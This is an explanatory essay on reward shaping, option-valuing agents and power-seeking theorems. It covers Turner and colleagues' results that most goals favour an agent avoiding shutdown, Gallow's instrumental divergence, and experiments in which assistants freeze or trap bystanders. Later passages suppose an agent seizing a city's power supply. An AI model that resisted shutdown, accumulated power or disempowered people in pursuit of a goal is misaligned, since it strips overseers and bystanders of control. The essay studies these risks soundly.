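Programmers have run into this problem with machines. A program that learns by trial and error may take a long time to reach a distant goal by chance, so designers often give it extra rewards along the way. They call this *reward shaping*, after the way psychologists train animals. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a particular place. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

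The slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give a version small enough to check by hand. A bicycle moves along a short road, where each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so the agent gains 1 by going forward and back again. Without discounting, it can collect more than 100 by repeating this for long enough, so it is better off never reaching the goal.

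The designer could fix this by also subtracting 3 for each step away from the goal. A step forward and a step back would then total −2, as they did before she added any rewards.

### The shaping theorem

The general form of this fix uses a potential function, which gives each state s a number Φ(s). When the agent moves from s to s′, the designer adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to its reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this addition never changes which behaviour is best, whatever numbers the designer picks. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Evan Porteus had established a similar result in 1975.

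To see why, follow an agent through the states s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_N, and let rᵢ be its ordinary reward at each step. Its total with the added rewards is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i\big[r_i + \gamma\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\big] = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i r_i \;+\; \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every state between the first and the last appears twice on the left. The agent gains γΦ(s₁) when it arrives at s₁, and on the next step it loses Φ(s₁), which is γΦ(s₁) after discounting. These amounts cancel, as do those for s₂, s₃ and the rest. If the process never stops, the term for the last state shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. That leaves only −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started, so its actions can't change it.

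The expected total of every plan therefore changes by the same amount, so the order of the plans stays the same. Klassen points out that nearly optimal behaviour also remains nearly optimal, because the change is the same for all plans, not just the best one.

Suppose the designer sets the potential at 5 while the holder has the voucher and 0 once she has spent it. Keeping it for a day then adds 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, and redeeming it adds −5. For a prize worth 6, her plans compare as follows.

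| Plan | Original worth | Worth with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Redeem now | 6 | 1 |
| Redeem tomorrow | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| Never redeem | 0 | −5 |

Every plan loses 5, so she still redeems the voucher at once. The designer has marked the voucher as promising, but the holder pays a small charge for each day she keeps it.

The designer can also keep the daily bonus if she rewards the holder for giving up the voucher. With a potential of −8, keeping the voucher adds 0.9 × (−8) + 8 = 0.8 a day, the same bonus that made the holder give up a prize worth 6. But redeeming the voucher now adds 8. Taking the prize is therefore worth 6 + 8 = 14, while keeping the voucher forever is worth 8, so the holder takes the prize. The original bonus made her hoard the voucher because redeeming it ended all her future bonuses and added no reward to offset the loss.

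*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that individual steps in a cycle can still bring positive shaping rewards, so it is too strong to say, as people sometimes do when summarising the theorem, that an agent can't earn any shaping reward by going round in a cycle. For example, the holder with the potential of −8 returns to the same state each day that she keeps the voucher and collects 0.8, yet she has no reason to go on keeping it.

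### A hint about where to go

People use a potential function because it speeds up learning without changing the goal. The ideal choice for Φ is the value function. Every state then has a value of zero under the new rewards, and any mistake causes an immediate expected loss, so the agent doesn't have to wait until the end to discover it.

A designer who knew the value function wouldn't need to train anything, but a rough guess at it can help. Ng and colleagues tried this on a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction about 80 per cent of the time. They estimated that reaching the goal from a cell 8 steps away would take about 8/0.8 = 10 moves, so they gave that cell a potential of −10.

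Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that one can get the same effect without changing the rewards. Some learning programs start with an estimate of how good each action is and then revise it. If one program starts with estimates based on Φ, and another starts without them but gets the shaping rewards, both make the same revisions throughout training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* adds that the two behave identically only if their way of choosing actions is unaffected when every action's estimate rises by the same amount.

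Shaping rewards therefore suit a designer who thinks options are a good sign of progress towards something else. They are no use to Beth, the diner who adds 2 for having a choice. She wants the choice to affect which restaurant she prefers, and a potential term that never affects an agent's preferences can't express something the agent values.

### In what sense the formula is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. As *Robusta* (2021) restates it, if an added reward doesn't fit the formula, there is some environment and some original reward for which no behaviour that is best with the addition is also best without it.

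Other bonuses don't always do harm. A bonus of 0.5 a day makes no difference when the holder's prize is worth 6 or 10. But with that bonus, keeping the voucher forever is worth 5, so she would refuse a prize worth 4. A designer can safely use the bonus if they know what the prizes will be, but should otherwise use the formula.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) connects the result with physics. A hiker's potential energy depends only on her height, so it is unchanged if she ends a walk where she began, whichever route she takes. *Reward Shaping* notes that Ng and colleagues' proof of necessity relies on a strong assumption about how actions can lead from one state to another, and that Jenner and colleagues proved a similar result with weaker assumptions.

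The same issue arises when researchers reward a machine for curiosity, for instance with a bonus for reaching states it has rarely seen. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes how to convert such bonuses into a form that preserves the best behaviour, even when they depend on the agent's history. However, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that an earlier method for converting any bonus changed the best behaviour in some cases. The researchers who found the fault suggested reducing the bonus during training so that it has no influence by the end.

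### What happens when an episode ends

The proof of the theorem relied on the last term, γᴺΦ(s_N), shrinking to zero. If the process stops after a finite number of steps, this term remains and depends on the agent's final state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that this term can reverse the agent's choice.

In his example, an agent can enter either of two goal states, each of which ends the episode. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent's current state has a potential of 0, so entering the first goal brings 1,000γ and entering the second brings 100 + 10γ. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, these are 900 and 109, so the agent picks the first goal even though its reward is 0. It does so whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

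Hoarding can return in the same way. Suppose the voucher has a potential of 5, the prize is worth only 4, and the episode ends after one step. If the holder redeems the voucher, she gets 4 − 5 = −1. If she keeps it, she gets 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. She does better by ending the episode with the voucher unused, because no later step subtracts its remaining potential.

Grześ's solution is to set Φ to zero in any state where an episode stops. Keeping the voucher then brings 0 − 5 = −5, so she redeems it. The same rule applies when a designer cuts training off after a fixed number of steps, and the state the agent is in at that point counts as the end. If the agent passes through that state in another episode without stopping, it can keep its usual potential.

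Grześ had earlier proposed cancelling the shaping reward for the last step instead. That doesn't work, because the agent keeps its credit for the state just before the end, and the designer may have given such states misleading potentials too. Without discounting, the designer can also safely give every end state the same potential, since the agent will collect that amount wherever it finishes. The problem can be worse with several agents. Grześ describes a game in which a large potential on a state that is bad for both players creates a new equilibrium where they both head for it.

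### Caring only about the start and the end

Ng and colleagues' potential function cancels out, but for some agents a potential function describes the whole goal. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to lotteries whose outcomes are histories. They add an axiom, *path-obliviousness*, which in effect requires an agent to care only about where a history starts and ends. A chess player who only wants to win has preferences of this kind, but a gymnast doesn't, because the judges score how she performs.

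If there is some state from which the agent can reach all the others, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that the utility of any history τ that leads from s to s′ is

$$u(\tau) = \varphi(s') - \varphi(s)$$

for some function φ. To construct it, they pick a state from which the agent can get everywhere else and give it any number. For each other state, φ is that number plus the utility of a route there. It doesn't matter which route they use, because all routes between the same two states are equally good. The axiom also implies that the utilities of successive stretches add up. If getting from the first state to s is worth 3 and getting from the first state to s′ is worth 7, then going from s to s′ must be worth 4.

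An agent like this gains nothing from a round trip, so it has no reason to ride in circles. It also can't value each day it keeps a voucher, because such a day starts and ends in the same state and must be worth zero.

Path-oblivious preferences don't guarantee that the agent will use its options, though. If φ is 8 for having the voucher and 6 for having good A, then redeeming the voucher for A is worth −2, so the agent keeps the voucher. A final state can include an unused option, and the designer may have scored that option above anything the agent can get with it. To prevent this, she has to score the voucher by what the agent will get with it, or leave it out of the final score.

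### A wine that keeps improving

An agent that assigns no utility to potential can also fail to act. The philosopher John Pollock imagined an immortal with a bottle of wine that gets better every day. Suppose drinking it on day n is worth n/(n + 1) to her, which is 1/2 on day 1, 2/3 on day 2 and 99/100 on day 99. Never drinking it is worth 0. If she waits whenever one more day would improve the wine, she never drinks it and gets 0, the worst possible outcome.

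The voucher's holder with a large daily bonus gets the most utility she can by keeping the voucher forever. The immortal gets the least she can, and her problem is that she has no best plan to choose. Bounding her utilities doesn't help, because they already lie between 0 and 1.

A plan doesn't help either if she can revise it. She might decide to drink the wine on day 99, but when that day comes she will again prefer to wait. She would be better off if someone could make her drink it then.

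She could instead settle for a plan that is nearly as good as any other, and drink once no later day could add more than 0.01. She would then open the bottle on day 99. This is sensible, but her utilities don't determine the limit of 0.01. With a limit of 0.001, she would wait until day 999.

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) proposes an axiom that rules out preferences like the immortal's. It requires the value of following one plan for n steps and then switching to another to approach the value of following the first plan forever as n grows. For the immortal, the value of waiting n days and then drinking approaches 1, but waiting forever is worth 0. Pitis regards the axiom as a mild form of impatience. His theory lets an agent give later rewards more weight than earlier ones for a while, as long as it discounts in the long run.

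The axiom doesn't rule out hoarding, because as n grows, the worth of keeping the voucher for n days and then redeeming it approaches the worth of keeping it forever, 10b. Pitis proves that any agent that maximises a sum of limited rewards with a fixed discount factor below 1 satisfies all seven of his axioms, so the voucher's holder does too. His axioms ensure that the distant future can't suddenly reverse the value of a plan, but they don't restrict what the agent is rewarded for.

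### Bounds and deadlines

Discounting gives the immortal a reason to open the wine. With a discount factor of 0.9 a day, opening it is worth 0.45 to her on day 1, 0.54 on day 2, 0.547 on day 3 and 0.525 on day 4, so she should open it on day 3. A 10 per cent chance each day that the bottle breaks would have the same effect. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh treat discounting in general as a chance that the process ends at each step.

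The upper limit on the wine's quality matters here. If the wine's worth grew by 20 per cent a day, its discounted worth would still grow by 8 per cent a day, since 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and there would again be no best day. A limit on utility or a steady discount alone may not give the immortal a best time to act, but the two together guarantee one.

A deadline can solve the problem without discounting. If she knows she will die after day 1,000, she can drink the wine on day 1,000. Real agents don't live forever, so Pollock's problem can't arise for them, but an agent with a distant deadline and no discounting may still wait a very long time for a tiny improvement.

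Deadlines are less helpful for the voucher. Suppose it expires in 30 days, the prize is worth 10, and the bonus is 1.1 a day. Waiting a day reduces the prize's value to the holder by a tenth, or 1, so she gains 0.1 overall. She therefore waits until the last day to redeem the voucher, when the prize, valued from the first day, is worth only 10 × 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.42. She also delays if the bonus ends early. With a prize worth 6 and a bonus of 0.8 a day for only five days, she collects all five bonuses before redeeming.

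To avoid any delay once the news has arrived, the designer must make each day's bonus less than the value the agent loses by waiting a day. If the smallest prize is 6, the bonus must be under 0.6 with a discount factor of 0.9, and under 0.06 with a discount factor of 0.99. The designer therefore needs to know the agent's patience and the least valuable prize it ought to accept, and if she knows that much, she could probably write a better goal.

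### Rewarding the use of an option

Many people who care about choice want to make choices as well as have them available. The designer can represent this by adding a one-time bonus c to the holder's utility when she redeems the voucher with both goods on offer. Redeeming it after n days is then worth 0.9ⁿ(v + c), which is highest when n = 0, and keeping it forever is worth nothing.

This fits the examples that motivated Sen's view better than a daily bonus does. He suggested that people may value choosing as an activity, and a person who fasts uses his option of a meal by turning it down. Beth also gets her 2 only when she goes out to eat, so she would have no reason to keep a restaurant booking forever.

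A bonus for choosing wouldn't help the immortal, because adding the same amount to every day on which she might drink the wine still leaves each day worse than the next. The bonus also gives an agent a reason to seek out pointless choices. Suppose the bonus is 2 and a voucher for either of two worthless goods costs 1. The agent gains 1 each time it buys and redeems a voucher, so it can keep doing this until the vouchers run out, like the bicycle riding in circles.

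The designer could make the bonus a tenth of the value of whatever the agent picks, so that choosing between worthless goods earns no bonus. But if a napkin counts as an alternative, the agent would still give up a little to have one added to a menu with one good dish. To prevent that, the designer has to decide which alternatives make a choice worth having.

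## Whether valuing outcomes alone prevents the pursuit of power

An agent that values only outcomes can still seek options, money and influence as means to those outcomes, and the people it pushes aside to get them lose just as much as they would to an agent with a potential term. The outcome-only agent may seem safer because it doesn't want these things for their own sake and gains no utility from having pointless choices.

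### Power as average attainable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked how often an agent would do best by seeking power if nobody knew its goal. In the paper, which they last revised in 2023, power means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they take a state s and a range of reward functions that the agent might have. For each reward function R, they work out V*(s), the value of s to an agent that acts as well as possible, and then average over the reward functions:

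$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't affect. The fraction turns a discounted total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets that state's reward forever, so its power is the average reward, 1/2. If it can move to either of two such states, it picks the better one, so its power is the average of the larger of two random numbers, 2/3. With n states to choose from, its power is n/(n + 1).

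This measure can differ from empowerment, which depends only on where an agent can be after a given number of steps. For example, two travellers might each have two possible lunch stops and two possible hotels. The first traveller's lunch stop determines her hotel, while the second can choose them separately. Both have 1 bit of empowerment at lunchtime and 1 bit at night, but the second has more power because she can always have both the better lunch and the better hotel.

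The definition assumes that the agent knows the best way to pursue each goal. Someone facing a counter of lottery tickets could pick the winning one, but we wouldn't say that she has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore give a second version, based on what the agent knows how to do. One of their examples has five end states, two of which are almost impossible to find by trial and error. With uniform rewards, learning alone raises the agent's power from 1/2, when it acts at random, to 3/4 once it can reach the three easy states and 5/6 once it can reach all five.

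### Swapping the end states

A powerful position is good on average over many goals, but it may not be good for the one goal an agent has. So Turner and colleagues also asked how many goals are best served by the path with more options.

In the simplest case, the left path leads to end state A, and the right path leads to a choice between B and C. The agent stays in its end state forever and cares only about its average reward, so it can ignore what happens on the way. Each state comes first in two of the six possible rankings. If all six are equally likely, the right path is best with probability 2/3.

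The general proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose A is worth 10, B 4 and C 1, so that the left path is best. Swapping the rewards of A and B makes the right path best. The same swap turns every reward function that favours the left path into one that favours the right, and no two of them turn into the same one. So among the six ways of assigning these numbers to the three states, the left path can't be best more often than the right. The right path is also best in the two cases where C is worth the most, so it is best in four cases and the left path in two.

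This argument doesn't depend on how the numbers were drawn. It requires only that the options on one path include a copy of the options on the other, but it guarantees only that the path with more options wins at least as often as the other. The figure of two thirds comes from the particular number of end states.

If shutting a robot down leads to one end state and leaving it on lets it choose among 99 others, shutdown comes first in only 1 in 100 of the possible rankings of these states. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man, where a player caught by a ghost reaches a "game over" state, while one who avoids the ghost can still reach thousands of other endings. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

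The count depends on how one describes the end states. If the robot can arrange a room in a thousand ways before someone switches it off, there are a thousand end states in which it is off. The robot still has a reason to avoid being shut down at once, but the count no longer gives it a reason to stay on forever. An agent that cares only about its next reward is as likely to go left as right.

An action that brings more power can also delay a better outcome. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is best for only a third of goals. A one-way road through three villages would give the same figures. A traveller can join it at the first village or the second, and can settle in any village she reaches. Joining at the first gives her more options, but unless she likes that village best, she spends a night there that she could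 have spent somewhere better.

The theorems apply to agents that act optimally in a finite environment they can fully observe, and few real programs meet these conditions. Turner and colleagues say that their results don't prove that superintelligent machines will seek power, though they conjecture that patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. But they measure power as the ability to achieve goals, which one agent can sometimes gain without taking it from another. They acknowledge that they don't yet have a formal account of when seeking power disempowers others.

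### Which means random desires favour

Nick Bostrom has argued that almost any goal would give an intelligent agent reasons to protect itself, preserve its goals, improve its mind, develop technology and gather resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests this claim and finds much less support for it. He first points out that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail.

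Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are random. The value she gives each possible world is drawn independently from a distribution that is symmetric about its mean, and the mean is the same for every world. The worlds include everything she does, so she may care about how she gets something as well as whether she gets it.

In any single choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. For example, there is a 50 per cent chance that she prefers seizing a power station to leaving it alone. With three or more acts, she is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance, if the strengths of her desires follow a bell curve.

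If an act leads to either of two worlds at even odds, its value is the average of two random numbers, so it is usually closer to the middle than the value of an act that leads to one world for certain. The standard deviation of the first act's value is about 71 per cent of the second's. An act with a middling value is seldom the best option or the worst. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia chooses the most predictable with a probability of about 38 per cent and the least predictable with a probability of about 29 per cent.

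Sia is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them, at least in simple cases. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. If she keeps them, she gets whichever of two worlds she now prefers, and if she changes them, she gets a third. When her values for the three worlds come from the same distribution, keeping them is best with probability 2/3, for the same reason that the path to two end states was best that often.

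Gallow's third finding is that Sia tends to favour acts that leave her more choices later. In one of his examples, each day she can take the prize on offer or wait for the next, and the game ends when she takes one. If there are ten prizes, and her desires depend only on which one she gets, she takes the first with probability 1/10 and otherwise waits.

But more choices don't always mean more safety or resources. In another example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, and every other plan starts with a round of roulette. So if she can commit to a plan, she will probably play, which keeps her choices open but risks her life.

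Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. An agent that improved its own mind could even leave more to chance, because it can't predict what it would do afterwards. It might also face fewer choices in a future without humans, since other agents often force it to make decisions. Gallow concludes that the three biases he did find give only weak support to the idea that a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe by default.

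These findings are compatible with the theorems about power. In both, having several options helps because the best of several random values tends to be higher than a single one. The disagreement is about how often gathering resources is like taking the right path. An agent that wants to deliver a quart of milk as quickly as possible gains nothing from a larger fleet of vans if acquiring them takes a week. An agent that wants to keep delivering milk for a century may benefit from waiting for the vans.

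### Goals that people train

Developers train machines for particular tasks, so a machine's goals aren't random draws from all possible goals. Gallow calls this a fair concern and sets it aside. Turner and colleagues likewise point out that their count weights every rearrangement of rewards equally, although designers are more likely to specify some than others. A designer who wants the agent to reach A can put the highest reward there, and the agent will take the left path every time.

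Turner and colleagues reply that a well-meaning designer may still find it hard to specify a goal that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Training can also make such behaviour more likely than it would be with a random goal. If a robot's reward is the number of parcels it delivers over its lifetime, it loses every later delivery if it is switched off early. That gives it a reason to avoid being switched off, no matter how many other goals would favour being switched off. If its whole reward instead comes from delivering one parcel and then switching itself off, it has no reason to stay on after the delivery.

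The two-thirds fraction therefore does not estimate how many trained machines would seek power. To estimate that, we would need to know which goals training produces, how patient the machines are and what they could gain by taking control.

### Nine options, nineteen options or no limit

Even when an outcome-based agent seeks power, it may want less of it than an agent that values power as an end. Suppose an agent can buy any number of options at 0.01 each. Each option has an unknown worth, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The agent decides how many to buy, sees what they are all worth and takes the best one. Since the best of n options has an average worth of n/(n + 1), buying n of them gives an expected net worth of

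$$\frac{n}{n+1} - 0.01\,n$$

The nth option raises the expected value of the best option by 1/(n(n + 1)). The ninth adds 1/90, or about 0.0111, which is more than what the agent gives up to get it. The tenth would add 1/110, or about 0.0091, which is less, so an agent that cares only about the result stops at nine.

A second agent also gets a bonus of 0.1 × log₂ n for having n options, which is a tenth of its empowerment if each option leads to a different state. The 19th option adds about 0.0026 from the result and 0.0078 from the bonus, or 0.0104 in total, so the agent buys it. The 20th would add only about 0.0098, so the agent stops at 19.

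A third agent gets a bonus of 0.011 for each option. Every option is then worth having, even if the agent is certain never to use it.

| Agent | Where it stops | Expected worth of the result, minus costs |
|---|---|---|
| Values only the result | 9 options | 0.81 |
| Adds 0.1 × log₂ n | 19 options | 0.76 |
| Adds 0.011 per option | Never | −9.00 by the thousandth option |

The form of the bonus matters as well as its size. A logarithmic bonus adds the same amount each time the number of options doubles. Each doubling takes twice as many purchases as the last, so the bonus for one more option eventually falls below any fixed price. A linear bonus adds the same amount for every option, so the third agent will spend 10 to get a result worth less than 1.

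The example assumes that the options are independent, that the price never changes, that the agent has enough money and no deadline, and that it buys all its options before looking at any of them. If an agent that values only the result could look at each option after buying it, it would stop at the first one worth at least 0.86, after about seven purchases on average.

The first two agents buy the same number of options in several cases. If the number multiplying log₂ n is below about 0.006, the bonus is too small to change the choice, and both agents buy nine. If only nine options are for sale, both buy them all. At a price between 0.27 and 0.5, each buys one. If options are free, neither agent has a reason to stop, because one more option always improves the expected result a little.

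An outcome-based agent therefore also buys more options when they are cheaper. At a price of 0.0001 each, it buys 99, while the agent with the logarithmic bonus buys about 1,450. The outcome-based agent also buys more when the options can be worth more. If their maximum value is 1,000 instead of 1 and the price is still 0.01, it buys 315.

The outcome-based agent stops because it needs only one good option. An agent that wants as many copies of a book as possible doesn't have this limit. If the paper for a copy costs 0.01 and each copy is worth 0.011 to the agent, it keeps buying paper as long as any is for sale, even without a potential term in its utility function. The price also includes only what the agent itself gives up. If it can take options from other people without giving anything up, it has no reason to stop because of their losses unless it cares about those people.

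### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that serves one person may be just as indifferent to everyone else. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this on small grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. In their first experiments, the user and the bystander each earned a reward for reaching a star. Both could stand on it at once, so their goals didn't conflict.

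Researchers trained assistants to increase a user's options under four measures: an estimate of empowerment, and the variance, number and entropy of the states the user might end up in. On a grid with a narrow hallway, the assistants learned under all four measures to block the hallway with a box, which left a bystander with less control than if the assistant had acted at random.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, a later revision of the paper, tests four kinds of assistant, each on 100 random layouts of a five-by-five grid. One version of each assistant was trained to maximise the user's empowerment, and the other to work out the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment, measured over three steps, than with an assistant that acted at random.

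| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant that infers a goal is the more outcome-based of the two, and it did at least as much harm in every row. The differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but those in the last two are much too large for that. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal and freezes him to prevent it. The assistant that maximises empowerment expects the bystander to move at random, so it has less reason to stop him.

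The bystander lost out in other ways too. Some assistants that could only push boxes stood on his goal for the rest of the episode. Others built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. In one layout, he started trapped in a corner where the user's goal never appeared, and the assistant learned to leave him there.

In that last case, whether the assistant disempowered the bystander depends on what it is compared with. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free him by accident, so one that leaves him trapped counts as having disempowered him, even though it does him no harm compared with an assistant that does nothing. The percentages therefore include failures to help as well as clear interference, such as freezing someone or standing on his goal.

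Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. On 106 layouts where an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had harmed the bystander, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. The sum gave both people equal weight, and the researchers see no obvious way to choose the right weights. Heitzig and Potham's formula for groups, which protects those with the least power, is one possible answer. But with either method, the assistant has to know what every person nearby can do, which is much harder in a hospital than on a grid with two simulated people.

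### Restraint or acquisition

Some people hope that an agent which keeps its options open will leave others alone. They argue that even a very capable agent can't predict which abilities, resources or ideas it will need, so it should avoid anything it can't undo. Humans and other machines may come up with ideas the agent would never have had, so destroying them, or forcing them all to live in one way, would close off futures it might later want. Self-interest would then restrain the agent, and nobody would have to work out which values to give it.

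The theorems about power support part of this argument. Turner and colleagues consider a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase immediately would remove options and add none, so most goals favour leaving it whole. For the same reason, most goals also favour the robot avoiding being switched off. In both cases the robot protects options that are useful to it, but people want it to protect only the vase.

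An agent can also take options from people without giving up any of its own. If it takes control of a city's electricity supply, it can always hand control back, so from its point of view it has done nothing irreversible, even though the residents have lost a great deal in the meantime. Uncertainty may give the agent a reason to put off destroying the city, but it is an equally good reason to take control now and decide later.

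Valuing other people's ideas may not lead the agent to protect many people either. Suppose each independent community will produce one idea, worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to the agent, and leaving a community alone lowers the agent's utility by 0.01. If the agent needs only the best idea, this is the same problem as buying options, and it will leave nine communities alone. Any protection would also be conditional, because the agent would have reason to stop people who began to build a rival machine that might close off more futures than those people were opening.

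Attainable utility preservation can make an agent more restrained, but only because it penalizes the agent for gaining ability. An agent that only wanted to keep its options open would not object to gaining more options.

The hope is more realistic for an agent that is trying to find out what people want and can learn this only by watching them choose freely. Forced choices would not show it what they want, so by Good's theorem it has a reason to wait and watch. This reason lasts only while the agent expects to learn something, so an agent that is sure it knows what people want, rightly or wrongly, no longer has it. The agent also needs a goal that refers to people's wishes, so its designers would still have to give it at least one of the values they had hoped to leave out.
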